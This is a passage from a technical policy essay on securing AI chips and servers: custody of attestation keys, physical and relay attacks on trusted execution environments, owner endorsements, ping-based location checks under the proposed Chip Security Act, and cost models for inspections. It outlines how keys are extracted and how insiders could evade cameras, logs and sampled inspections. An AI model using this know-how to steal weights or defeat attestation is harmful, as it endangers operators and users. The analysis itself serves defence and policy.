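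EY, an accounting firm, concluded with "reasonable assurance", the profession's usual standard, that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. EY did not examine physical security at the three companies that rent data centre space to Apple. Apple relies on those companies' own audit reports, which it reviews once a year. The audit is therefore much stronger evidence for Apple's account of how servers enter the fleet than for any claim about who can touch them afterwards.

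The order of the steps is sensible. The images give inspectors a reference for that server, and the switch covers the journey, when no one is taking images. Because the certificate comes last, users' devices never accept a server diverted on the way. A thief would have to get round the switch and the seal, leave no visible change, and avoid any discrepancy between the teams' records.

Apple also tries to limit the damage if one server is compromised. A user's device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, and the system that picks the group doesn't know who the user is. An attacker with one compromised server would see a small, random portion of requests and could not target a chosen person. This works well for prompts but not for model weights, because a server needs the weights, or its share of them, to answer any request. One compromised machine may therefore be all a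 weight thief needs.

In 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of every piece of hardware in that fleet. Attestation of any component that an attacker could use to extract user data has to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An Intel key stolen through TEE.fail would therefore no longer be enough to forge attestation, especially if it came from a processor outside the ledger. Two roots of trust help less against an attacker who is alone with a server from the fleet and can reach both, though the attacker would still need a working attack on each.

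### One unobserved hour

Suppose an honest cloud provider orders a new server for the AI company in the earlier example. On the way, the server spends an hour in a warehouse with no camera or guard. A thief opens it, extracts its attestation key, and puts everything back as it was.

An hour could be enough to extract an attestation key. WireTap extracted one from SGX within 45 minutes, and TEE.fail needed to observe only one signing operation. Fitting the equipment and starting the machine would take extra time, but a thief could rehearse on an identical server.

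The provider then runs every check it has:

| Check on arrival | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Component inventory | Pass | Every part is the original |
| Photographs and X-rays | Pass | The thief's equipment is gone |
| Firmware hashes | Pass | The original firmware is in place |
| Challenge to the chip | Pass | The chip still has its key |
| Registry lookup | Pass | The key is the one the maker registered |
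| Seal and tamper switch | Depends | The thief may or may not have defeated them |

The first five checks all pass because each examines the machine as it is now, and copying a secret does not necessarily change the machine. If the theft leaves the server unchanged, no inspection of it, however thorough, can show whether the secret was copied.

A short list of approved processors also fails here, because this key comes from a chip on the list.

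Some thefts of a chip's secret leave a permanent mark. One version of BadFuse, for example, writes an alternative key into the processor's fuses, which stay set. An attack that only listens to the memory bus leaves no such mark, so the provider can learn of the gap in custody only from evidence created at the time that the thief could not undo, such as a tripped switch or a recording. A chip could provide similar evidence by keeping a permanent count of its start-ups, which a buyer could compare with the factory's figure. The count would expose a thief who had to switch the machine on, but not one who could read the secret with the power off.

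Flashbots proposes sending chips random challenges every few minutes or hours and treating a missed answer as suspicious. This could reveal an attack that takes a working machine offline. The challenges cannot cover a server in a crate, which is switched off and may not be registered yet. Flashbots acknowledges that they also miss attacks that leave the chip running.

### When custody has to begin

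A secret that can never be replaced needs an unbroken chain of custody from its creation until nobody accepts it any more. Any gap breaks the guarantee, and perfect records afterwards do not restore it.

The position improves if the key depends on a second secret that the owner adds later:

key = f(factory secret, owner secret)

A thief who copied the factory secret in the warehouse cannot calculate this key without the owner secret, which did not exist at the time. The owner secret has 256 random bits, so guessing it is infeasible. This key therefore depends on secrecy only from the moment the owner secret enters the chip.

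| Secret | When it first exists | Can the owner replace it after delivery? | When custody must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root secret in fuses | During manufacture or testing | No | When the chip or factory generates it |
| PUF response | When the foundry finishes the circuit | No | Before anyone can power up the chip and read it |
| Attestation key based on the root secret | When the chip derives it | Yes on AMD, through an update, but this fails if the thief has the root secret | As for the root secret |
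| Owner secret | When the owner takes over the machine | Yes | When the chip receives or generates it |
| Workload key | When the customer creates it | Yes, but not for data already stolen | When the customer creates it |

Open designs already allow secrets to be added after manufacture. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* separates the maker's identity, which the factory sets once, from owner secrets, which can be added during a later transfer of ownership. Caliptra has one set of fuses for the factory's 512-bit seed and, according to CHIPS Alliance, another for 256 bits of "field entropy", or randomness for use once the chip has left the factory. The alliance presents renewable identities mainly as a convenience for second-hand buyers, who don't want to inherit the previous owner's identity, but they are just as useful to a first owner who doesn't trust the delivery.

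The protection that the new secret gives depends on where it enters the key derivation. In version 1.0.0 of OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, an intermediate key on the way to the owner's keys combined the maker's root key with a secret set at ownership transfer. The current version uses a seed from the factory in place of that secret. Someone who copied all the factory's secrets could now calculate the intermediate key, so the owner's protection has to come from a secret added later in the derivation. The older arrangement also had a weakness, because the chip's maker supplied the transfer secret and could have kept a copy.

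Replacing the secret works only under three conditions. The first is that the chip and its firmware are sound, because an altered chip could leak the new secret immediately. Imaging and inventories help check this. They cannot detect a copied key, but they can show that the thief left nothing behind to copy the next one. The circuit itself cannot be reset, so its custody has to begin at the design stage.

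The second concerns how the key server learns the new public key. If the chip sends it over the network, signed with its old key, the thief can send a key of their own in the same way. Somebody the company trusts has to collect the new public key at the machine, through a direct connection, after custody has begun.

The third is that verifiers stop accepting the old identity. The AI company can set its key server to require the new key. Other customers may still accept any chip with the maker's certificate, so the thief can use the stolen key to deceive them unless the maker revokes it.

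Apple's late certificate partly addresses this. Only servers that pass inspection receive one, but it certifies keys that depend on a secret already in the server's fuses. If someone had copied that secret before Apple sealed the server, the images, the switch and the ceremony would not reveal the copying. For that earlier period, Apple relies on the chip's design, which has to generate the secret internally and never release it. This seems considerably safer than injecting a key, but users have to trust Apple's chip designers and foundry, whose work the outside observer at the data centre cannot check.

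Owner secrets also don't protect against the owner. If a regulator wants proof of what a developer ran on its own machines, an inspector would have to set the new secret and then prevent the developer from being alone with the hardware. The cloud provider's server has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a technician later spends an unrecorded hour with it, the company has to assume that the new secret has been stolen too, and set another.

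## Monitoring the owner, location and physical access of installed machines

A cloud provider can put guards around a server, but the attestation report that a distant customer checks looks the same without them.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines (CVMs). Anyone can download this firmware and run it on an Intel server in a basement. The resulting TDX report looks exactly like one from Google's data centre, because Google signs nothing in either report.

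According to the essay, people confuse isolation and measurement, which chip makers provide, with custody, which they don't. Proof of custody would be a checkable statement of who controls the hardware and whether they protect it from tampering. Customers can look for substitutes by having the owner vouch for the machine, measuring how far away it is, or sending someone to inspect it.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

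Relay attacks, like the one with the borrowed GPU report, can also work on an ordinary network connection. A customer normally reaches a CVM over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. TLS shows that the server has the private key for a named service, and attestation shows that a CVM with a known measurement is running. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that both proofs can be valid but belong to different endpoints. Attested TLS designs try to link the two proofs, usually by putting data from the connection, such as the server's certificate, into the part of the attestation report that the CVM can fill in freely.

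Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of joining them and found that none prevented relay attacks, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A client could verify a legitimate server and then encrypt its data for a malicious one. The weakness affected working systems, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

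Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, distinguishes two attacks of this kind:

- **Diversion.** Two machines run the same approved software, so their measurements match. An attacker steers a connection meant for one machine to the other, and the client notices nothing.
- **Session relay.** The attacker opens an attested connection to the genuine CVM, reuses its session data in a separate connection to the client, and reads both.

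Sakurai argues that diversion is dangerous only if the other machine is easier to attack physically. That seems right, since a client loses little when its data goes to an identical CVM in an equally secure building. He also argues that a session relay fails against the better designs unless the attacker has stolen a private key from the CVM or the chip, which he assumes takes a physical attack. That assumption seems too optimistic, given the software attacks on AMD's processors described earlier.

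Better protocols can tie the evidence to the machine receiving the data. The September 2026 paper on session attestation proposes doing this by attesting the origin of the key material that the server uses for the current connection. But even a perfect link only ensures that the client is talking to the CVM whose report it checked. It does not protect the data if an attacker runs the approved software on their own server with an interposer attached.

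### Having the owner vouch for the machine

Several designs let a key server request a second piece of evidence, showing that the machine belongs to an organisation the customer trusts.

AMD's version is the alternative signing key described earlier, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD keeps a secret seed for each registered cloud provider and derives the key from it. The provider requests the key for a particular chip, which then signs its reports with the VLEK instead of its own attestation key. AMD's certificate links the report to the provider. AMD intends the system for cloud companies, so a bank or a blockchain network probably couldn't use it for its own servers.

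With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), the owner signs a statement listing the platform's Platform Instance ID (PIID). This ID also appears in the certificate for the platform's Provisioning Certification Key, and the customer compares the two.

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), proposed by Rezabek and colleagues, relies on a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard component that stores keys and signs records of a machine's state. The report from the confidential virtual machine (CVM) authenticates a key in a virtual TPM running on the host. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, linking the CVM to the provider. Some variants also use a physical TPM on the motherboard.

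TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, resembles POE but works with processors from different makers. It uses whatever permanent number the processor already has. Suppose a provider owns chip 7041. The provider checks the maker's certificate, reads the number and issues its own certificate for the chip. A thief who owns chip 9902 can copy the provider's public certificate and present it with a genuine report from 9902, but the customer sees that the numbers differ and rejects the report. A report forged with a key stolen from 9902 also fails, because the maker's certificate ties that key to 9902, but one forged with a key stolen from 7041 would pass.

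| Design | Identifier | Who signs | Measured overhead | What the customer still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | A key derived from the provider's seed | AMD | Not measured by Sakurai | AMD and the provider keep the key secret, and the provider guards its machines |
| POE | PIID | The owner | Not measured by Sakurai | The owner signs only for machines it guards |
| DCEA | The TPM's endorsement key | The cloud provider | About 300 ms for a virtual TPM, 550 ms for a physical one | The TPM is sound, and the provider guards its machines |
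| TEE Anchor | The chip's permanent number | Any organisation | About 5 ms | The organisation guards its machines, and nobody copied the chip's secret earlier |

Sakurai presents the difference in speed as an advantage over DCEA. The figures are not quite comparable, since one is the time to check certificates and the other is the time to get a signature from a TPM. Half a second also matters little to a server that attests once and then spends minutes loading a large model. A better argument against the TPM is that it adds another component to attack, and researchers have already broken TPMs without physical access.

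TEE Anchor's main advantage is that it covers Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA, whereas POE covers only the two Intel systems and VLEK only AMD's. Sakurai tested the Arm version in emulation because no production hardware was available. An owner can also revoke its certificate for a compromised or sold machine without waiting for the chip maker. However, a provider that prefers to keep its chips unidentifiable could not do so with TEE Anchor.

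POE copes better than TEE Anchor when someone may have tampered with a server during delivery. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, a factory reset of SGX gives the platform a new PIID, and reports forged under the old one no longer match the owner's current endorsement. An owner worried that a server was left unobserved in a warehouse could therefore reset it on arrival and sign the new PIID. TEE Anchor's identifier is permanent, and Sakurai lists resettable identifiers as future work.

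When the essay appeared, adoption was uneven. Microsoft's Azure signed for its CVMs through a virtual TPM. Amazon's Nitro system produced a single report signed by Amazon, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so it doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Google had no equivalent for TDX or SEV-SNP, though one was reportedly in development. Smaller hosting companies also offered nothing. The essay described Intel's POE tools as unreleased, but Sakurai reports that Intel now ships them with its attestation software.

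Some blockchain networks already use these signatures to decide which machines to admit. Secret Network lets machines on Azure join without manual approval, while other machines must be on a whitelist or be approved by a vote of the network's members.

### Why the operator's guards still matter

An owner's signature records its claim to a machine, normally made at registration. If a technician fits an interposer a year later, the chip's number stays the same and the certificate remains valid. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, whether through bad management or a compromised supply chain.

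It may be reasonable for a customer of a large cloud provider to rely on the operator's security. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. An outsider would struggle to reach a server. But an insider who gets past those controls would need only about 15 minutes to carry out TEE.fail, according to the essay.

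The engineer thinks such an attack would be hard to keep secret, because people would have to obtain the equipment, bring it in, install it and retrieve the data. A government could avoid these steps by sending the provider a legal demand. In 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient from telling the customer. Secret demands are therefore routine, though a demand for records is very different from an order to tap a memory bus. The essay also speculates that a government could obtain root keys from Intel or AMD and combine them with the cloud provider's control of the host.

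The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple. She thinks it is a mistake to use the technology to avoid having to trust the host. She sees its value in making it too expensive for anyone to compel disclosure of customers' data, and says a provider has a strong commercial reason not to steal the data because one whistleblower could destroy its business. Her argument works for a large company with a reputation to lose, but it is much weaker for an unknown operator that recently joined a blockchain network.

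If several operators run the same calculation, one honest operator can expose a wrong answer. But using more operators can make secret model weights less secure, because someone could steal the weights from any operator that holds them.

An owner's signature is also nearly useless when the owner is the suspect, so someone else has to vouch for the machines. Proof of Cloud, an alliance that includes several blockchain projects, sends people to confirm that particular chips are in a particular provider's facility. New entries in its registry require a majority vote. When the Ritual engineer wrote, only these visits were in operation, and automatic and continuous checks were still planned.

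### How signal speed limits distance

A chip's location is easier to test without trusting its owner. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond through a vacuum and about 200 km through ordinary optical fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds at most 150 km to the possible distance, or 100 km if the whole route is fibre.

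Suppose a chip is meant to be in a data centre in Singapore, where the landmark also is. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away.

| Round-trip time | Greatest distance through fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Could the chip be on Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | No |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
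| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

A cautious verifier would use the speed of light, because a radio link can come close to it. Real cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so a smuggler would struggle to get near either limit.

The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows. A short reply time therefore rules out distant places, but a long one proves very little, since the 30-millisecond reply could come from Hainan or from Singapore over a congested network. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, or use several landmarks, since the chip must be within the distance limit for each. If the chip takes 5 milliseconds to sign and the verifier cannot safely subtract that time, the distance limit grows by 750 km.

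IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes this method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. Former engineer Tim Fist says in a TechSpot article that it would show which country a chip is in.

A location check based on a chip's private signing key works only if the key has stayed inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted a GPU's key could leave it on a cheap computer in Singapore and ship the GPU to China. The landmark would still receive a correct signature in 3 milliseconds. The check is therefore only as reliable as the chip's root of trust.

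### What location checks can do about smuggling

Interest in these checks comes mainly from US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 of these chips were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025. The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, about a report he wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen.

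The CSET team compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, including GPS and network-delay checks (which CSET calls ping-based location verification). It assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and network-delay checks met all four criteria. The other methods failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

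The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one, network-delay checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. CSET still sees serious limitations in network-delay checks and recommends supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. It expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

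### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of this checking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A version offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a choice of mechanisms. They include:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
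- periodic statements by a US-based company, its subsidiary or another entity the department considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- network-delay checks using trusted landmark servers.

The amendment calls the company statements "attestations", but they are promises by people and have nothing to do with a chip's signed report.

| Time after the Act becomes law | What happens |
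|---|---|
| 210 days | The department reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | It publishes proposed rules |
| 1 year | It issues the final rule and requires exported chips to have a mechanism |
| 2 years | It reports on possible improvements, and does so again each year for three years |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | It may require stronger mechanisms |

The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The rules would not apply to chips in the United States, and the department could vary them by region and company, or waive them if they put too great a burden on US competitiveness.

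Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act's first version, from May 2025, allowed only 180 days for the initial requirement, and that stronger mechanisms might now take about four years. Rehman has no legal training, but the dates match the June text. The March version that Rehman quotes required the final rule to make companies report evidence of tampering and chips whose location they could not confirm, but the June text says only that the rule "may include" this requirement.

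The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. By July it was part of a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, according to a newsletter posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a set of chip measures for the final package. The negotiated text, released on 8 December, includes the Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote, so the Act was not yet law. The negotiators may have changed the June wording.

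The chip industry's main trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). NVIDIA already offers customers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that monitors chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in.

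Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill. But Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions a demonstration of network-delay checks on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, and CSET considers the method viable. "Untested" may still fairly describe using it on every exported chip.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. That would be a stricter requirement than the June text, which would allow periodic audits. The article's stronger objection is that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A GPU in Singapore might be serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China.

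Supporters see the Act as a practical way to enforce rules that smugglers have repeatedly evaded. American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action wrote to House leaders in August urging them to keep it in the final bill (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns on AI safety, also rejects fears of government surveillance, saying that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That assurance overstates the protection in the June text, which lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip.

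### What could notice an interposer

Location checks can help a regulator looking for smuggled chips find out whether a GPU has left its approved destination, but they don't show an AI company protecting its weights whether anyone has opened the server. A genuine GPU with an intact key can be in the right building and pass every location check while an interposer sits a few centimetres away, on the memory of the processor that controls the GPU.

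| Method | What it can find | Could it notice an interposer? |
|---|---|---|
| Network-delay check | A chip that is too far away to answer in time | No |
| Company statement | Chips that the company admits are missing | No, unless the company has looked inside |
| Inventory | Missing or replaced parts that have an identity | Not a passive interposer |
| Access log | Who entered the room, and when | Not directly, but it may record the visit |
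| Camera | Someone opening the server | Possibly, if it has a clear view and somebody checks the footage |
| Surprise inspection with the case closed | Missing servers | No |
| Surprise inspection with the case open | Added parts on the board | Yes, if the interposer is still there |

Cameras and access logs work best when someone compares them with other records. An attacker has to switch the server off to fit an interposer board, so a shutdown with no matching repair order is a reason to look at the footage. A technician who replaces memory modules as part of the job is much harder to catch, because the door log, the repair order and most of the footage would look normal. Only someone who examined the memory slots before the case was closed would see the interposer.

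Monitoring memory speed would not reveal DDRop's interposer, which runs at full speed. The attacker also controls the host's software and could make it report a false speed.

Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because the owner could otherwise move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors use surprise visits alongside scheduled ones for the same reason. The June text specifies only "periodic" audits. The notice must be even shorter for interposers, because one fits in a bag and might be removed during a delay at the front desk. Hiding a large shipment of smuggled GPUs takes trucks and another building.

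To check for tampering, inspectors also need permission to open servers and a trusted picture of how the board should look. An inspector who counts GPUs and reads their serial numbers to detect smuggling needs neither. The June text still leaves some room for tampering checks, because the department's two-year assessment must examine ways to prevent tampering and estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale.

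The timing of an inspection matters most for stolen keys. DDRop needs its interposer in place throughout the attack, so an inspection at any point during the attack can find it. A thief using TEE.fail can take the attestation key in one visit and then remove the interposer. After that, only a record of the visit can reveal the theft. The operator usually owns the cameras and logs, so if the operator is the suspect, the inspector needs recordings that the operator cannot edit or switch off without leaving a trace.

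## How far monitoring raises the cost of an attack

AMD and Intel plan no fix for physical attacks on memory in the chips they have already sold. Owners of those machines therefore depend largely on keeping attackers out, or on catching the ones who get in. The argument that this works has four premises:

1. The attacker needs physical access to a machine that somebody is monitoring.
2. Monitoring makes it harder or riskier to get that access in secret.
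3. The attacker has something to lose from exposure.
4. The extra cost and risk outweigh what the attacker stands to gain.

The first premise is false for several attacks, whoever carries them out. A thief can extract an attestation key from a server at home, and the software-only attack that Shen and Qin published needs no visit to the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes another, BadAML. When a virtual machine starts, the host passes it tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain small programs that the virtual machine's operating system runs, and a malicious host can use them to read and change the virtual machine's private memory. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced this attack on a server with SEV-SNP, where a camera pointed at the server would have shown nothing unusual.

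### Insiders, criminals, operators and states

For attacks that do require a visit, the other premises fit some attackers much better than others.

Monitoring is best suited to deterring insiders. A technician can walk past the guards, but door logs, cameras and repair records link the visit to that technician, who could lose their career or go to prison. The main weakness is that an insider can disguise an attack as a routine repair.

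An outside criminal would struggle to get into a well-guarded building, and would probably bribe an insider or buy a server instead. A gang in a country that won't extradite its members may not care much about being identified, but the insider it bribes does care, which raises the price of the bribe.

If the operator is the attacker, the second premise fails unless the monitors are accountable to someone else. The third premise holds for a large cloud provider with a reputation to lose, but a little-known company could close and reopen under another name.

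A state can order an operator in its territory to admit its agents and keep quiet, in which case the guards help the attacker. The essay on permissionless TEEs advises customers to assume that a government can defeat the protection if it can reach the machines and all their communication links. A state attacking a data centre abroad is in a weaker position because it needs an insider there and may want to avoid a diplomatic crisis.

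### When an attack pays

A simple model makes the fourth premise more precise. Let G be the attacker's gain, c the cost of the attack, q the probability of detection and L the penalty if detected. If detection also deprives the attacker of the gain, the attack pays on average when:

(1 − q)G − c − qL > 0

Rearranging this shows how likely detection has to be for the attack to stop paying:

q ≥ (G − c) / (G + L)

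The theft of model weights is often detected too late to take back the attacker's gain, G. In that case, the probability of detection at which the attack stops being profitable rises to (G − c) / L. If the penalty, L, is smaller than the net gain, G − c, even certain detection would still leave the attack profitable.

The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, to show how much the answer depends on the attacker:

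| Attacker | G | c | L | Detection needed if it stops the gain | Detection needed if it comes too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 2 | 0.1 | 8 | 19% | 24% |
| Criminal gang | 20 | 1 | 20 | 48% | 95% |
| Large cloud provider | 100 | 1 | 5,000 | 2% | 2% |
| Little-known hosting company | 100 | 1 | 5 | 94% | No level is enough |
| State | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 90% | No level is enough |

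The cloud provider and the little-known host have the same opportunity to attack, but a small risk of exposure deters only the cloud provider, because it has a lot to lose. This is the strongest argument for renting from such a company.

In the model, raising c also does little when the prize is large. Doubling the gang's costs from $1 million to $2 million lowers the probability of detection needed to deter it only from 48 to 45 percent. The parts for an interposer cost so little that they hardly affect the calculation for any of these attackers. Monitoring has to work mainly by raising q and by detecting attacks early enough to stop the theft.

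Attackers act on their own estimate of q, so a hidden camera may catch someone without deterring them. The model also treats money, prison and diplomatic embarrassment as interchangeable, so it is useful for comparing situations but not for predicting what a particular government will do.

### Covert attackers and three tiers

The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call someone who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught a "covert adversary". Such an attacker has to stay hidden on every attempt, so they are easier to defend against than an open attacker, who can fail many times and keep trying.

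*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a related classification from earlier work by Aarne and others. In minimally adversarial settings, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In covertly adversarial settings, they spend heavily but still want to hide, and in openly adversarial settings, they don't care who finds out. Monitoring deters the first two groups, but against the third it can only help the victim respond.

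Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, divides attackers by resources instead. The paper, published in April, concerns owners who want to evade rules built into their own chips:

| Tier | Likely attacks | What the defence should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial companies | Mostly flaws in firmware and licence checks | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| Well-resourced groups other than states | Voltage glitches, and reading secrets from power use or electromagnetic signals | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
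| States | Opening and editing chips, or planting a backdoor in the supply chain | Make sure an attack leaves evidence |

Ansari compares the standard for states to nuclear inspection. Inspectors can make it hard for a country to divert material unnoticed, though they can't make diversion physically impossible. Hardware that shows evidence of tampering is a much more realistic goal than tamper-proof hardware.

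However, the tiers understate two dangers to attestation. Ansari expects commercial companies to rely mostly on logical flaws, but TEE.fail put a physical attack within the budget of almost any company. Ansari also argues that a state's physical attacks do not scale, because probing thousands of chips one by one is implausible. That argument is good when every chip enforces a rule separately, as with an off-switch, but much weaker when one stolen key can sign reports that verifiers accept from any computer.

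### Random inspections

Nobody can open every server in a large fleet every week, so inspectors have to take samples. Suppose that a fraction f of the machines carries an alteration, and that an inspection of an altered machine finds it with probability s. In a large fleet, the chance that n random inspections all miss is:

(1 − f × s)ⁿ

If 0.1 percent of the machines are altered and inspections are perfect, the chance that n inspections find no altered machine is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when n is about 3,000, so 3,000 inspections have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The number needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet, as long as the fleet is large, so the share of machines to inspect falls from 3 percent in a fleet of 100,000 to 0.3 percent in a fleet of a million.

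If only one machine has been altered, a 95 percent chance of finding it requires inspecting 95 percent of the fleet, because even a perfect inspection rules out only one machine.

| Machines altered | Inspections catch | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of a large fleet | Every alteration | About 3,000 |
| 0.1% of a large fleet | Half | About 6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Every alteration | 95,000 |
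| 1 in 100,000 | Half | Out of reach, since inspecting every machine once gives only 50% |

Stealing an attestation key resembles the case of a single altered machine. The thief needs only one server, because the forged reports can come from any computer. If the thief uses a passive interposer and then removes it, s falls to zero, and inspectors would find nothing even if they checked all 100,000 machines. The thief may also have taken the key from a server outside the fleet, which inspectors would never visit.

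Inspectors have more chances to find an interposer that has to stay in place. If they open a new random sample of 3 percent of the fleet every month, they have about a 31 percent chance of finding a single altered machine within a year. By the figures above, that risk might deter a technician but not a gang.

#### Making the attacker alter more machines

Sampling works well against attacks that involve many machines, and a verifier can push attackers towards such attacks. It can keep a register of approved machines, each with its own key, and refuse to accept one identity for several machines. An attacker who wants false reports from 1,000 servers must then steal 1,000 keys or keep 1,000 servers altered.

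Inspecting a sample of servers for tampering helps a regulator more than it helps an AI company guarding its weights, because a hidden training run would involve many servers, while a thief may need only one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for activities that use thousands of AI chips for months. A hidden training run on 8,000 GPUs, with eight in each server, would involve 1,000 servers. If the owner has 100,000 servers and has to tamper with all 1,000 involved, inspecting about 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding a tampered one, assuming the inspections never miss tampering.

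Baker and colleagues also propose taking apart a random sample of chips to look for hardware Trojans. One chip may be enough to find a Trojan in the masks, but if someone altered one chip in a thousand, inspectors would have to destroy about 3,000. At $30,000 a chip, that would cost $90 million, not including microscope time. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to speed up the work, such as exposing a different layer in each of several copies and examining them all at once, but these destroy even more chips.

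### False alarms and deniability

If each of 100,000 servers had a tamper sensor that gave a false alarm once every ten years, there would be about 27 false alarms a day. The alarm from a single real attack in a year would be hidden among about 10,000 false ones. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips, particularly if the enclosure responds by shutting the hardware down.

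False alarms also give an attacker an excuse. If heat or vibration often makes sensors fail, an operator caught tampering can blame a faulty sensor. In the model, q is therefore the chance that all three of these things happen: an alarm sounds, someone investigates it properly, and whoever can impose the penalty is convinced by the evidence. If those chances are 90, 20 and 50 percent, q is only 9 percent.

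Checking alarms against shutdown and access records helps to identify false alarms. The parties can also test the sensors in advance to learn how often they fail. They can agree on how to respond to an alarm, perhaps starting with a second reading and ending with a laboratory examination.

A company protecting its weights can respond to any unexplained alarm without proving who is to blame. It can stop sending secrets to the server, then have someone inspect it and set a new owner secret. This is expensive if alarms are frequent, but it limits the thief's gain. A regulator needs much better evidence to punish a company or accuse another government.

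### Corrupt monitors and new routes for spying

If one guard or inspector can conceal an attack, the attacker may only have to bribe that person. Apple's use of three teams and an outside observer makes this harder. If each of two monitors has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, and the chances are independent, there is only a 1 percent chance that both are corrupt. But the chances are not independent if the same government can compel both monitors.

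Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as separate layers of verification, partly because they are simple and have been used before. How well they work depends on how many accomplices an attack needs and how loyal they are. If ten people know about an attack and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. Hiding a training run across a thousand servers could easily involve that many people. Copying a key from one server might involve only one technician, in which case there would be no accomplice to report it.

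Monitoring can also create opportunities for attacks and leaks. An inspector who opens a server to look for an interposer could fit one. Cameras may record screens or reveal how a company has arranged its hardware, and a networked monitoring device might send information out. Baker and colleagues recommend vetting and restricting such devices, limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The obvious precaution for physical inspections is to let nobody work on an open server alone. The company's own staff should be able to watch the inspectors, and inspectors from a rival country should not bring in equipment that the company hasn't examined.

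These precautions make inspections slower and more expensive, so inspectors can carry out fewer of them. A company might reasonably decide that letting strangers open its servers is a bigger risk than the interposers they are looking for, but a regulator that suspects the company cannot leave that decision to it.

### Practice on identical machines

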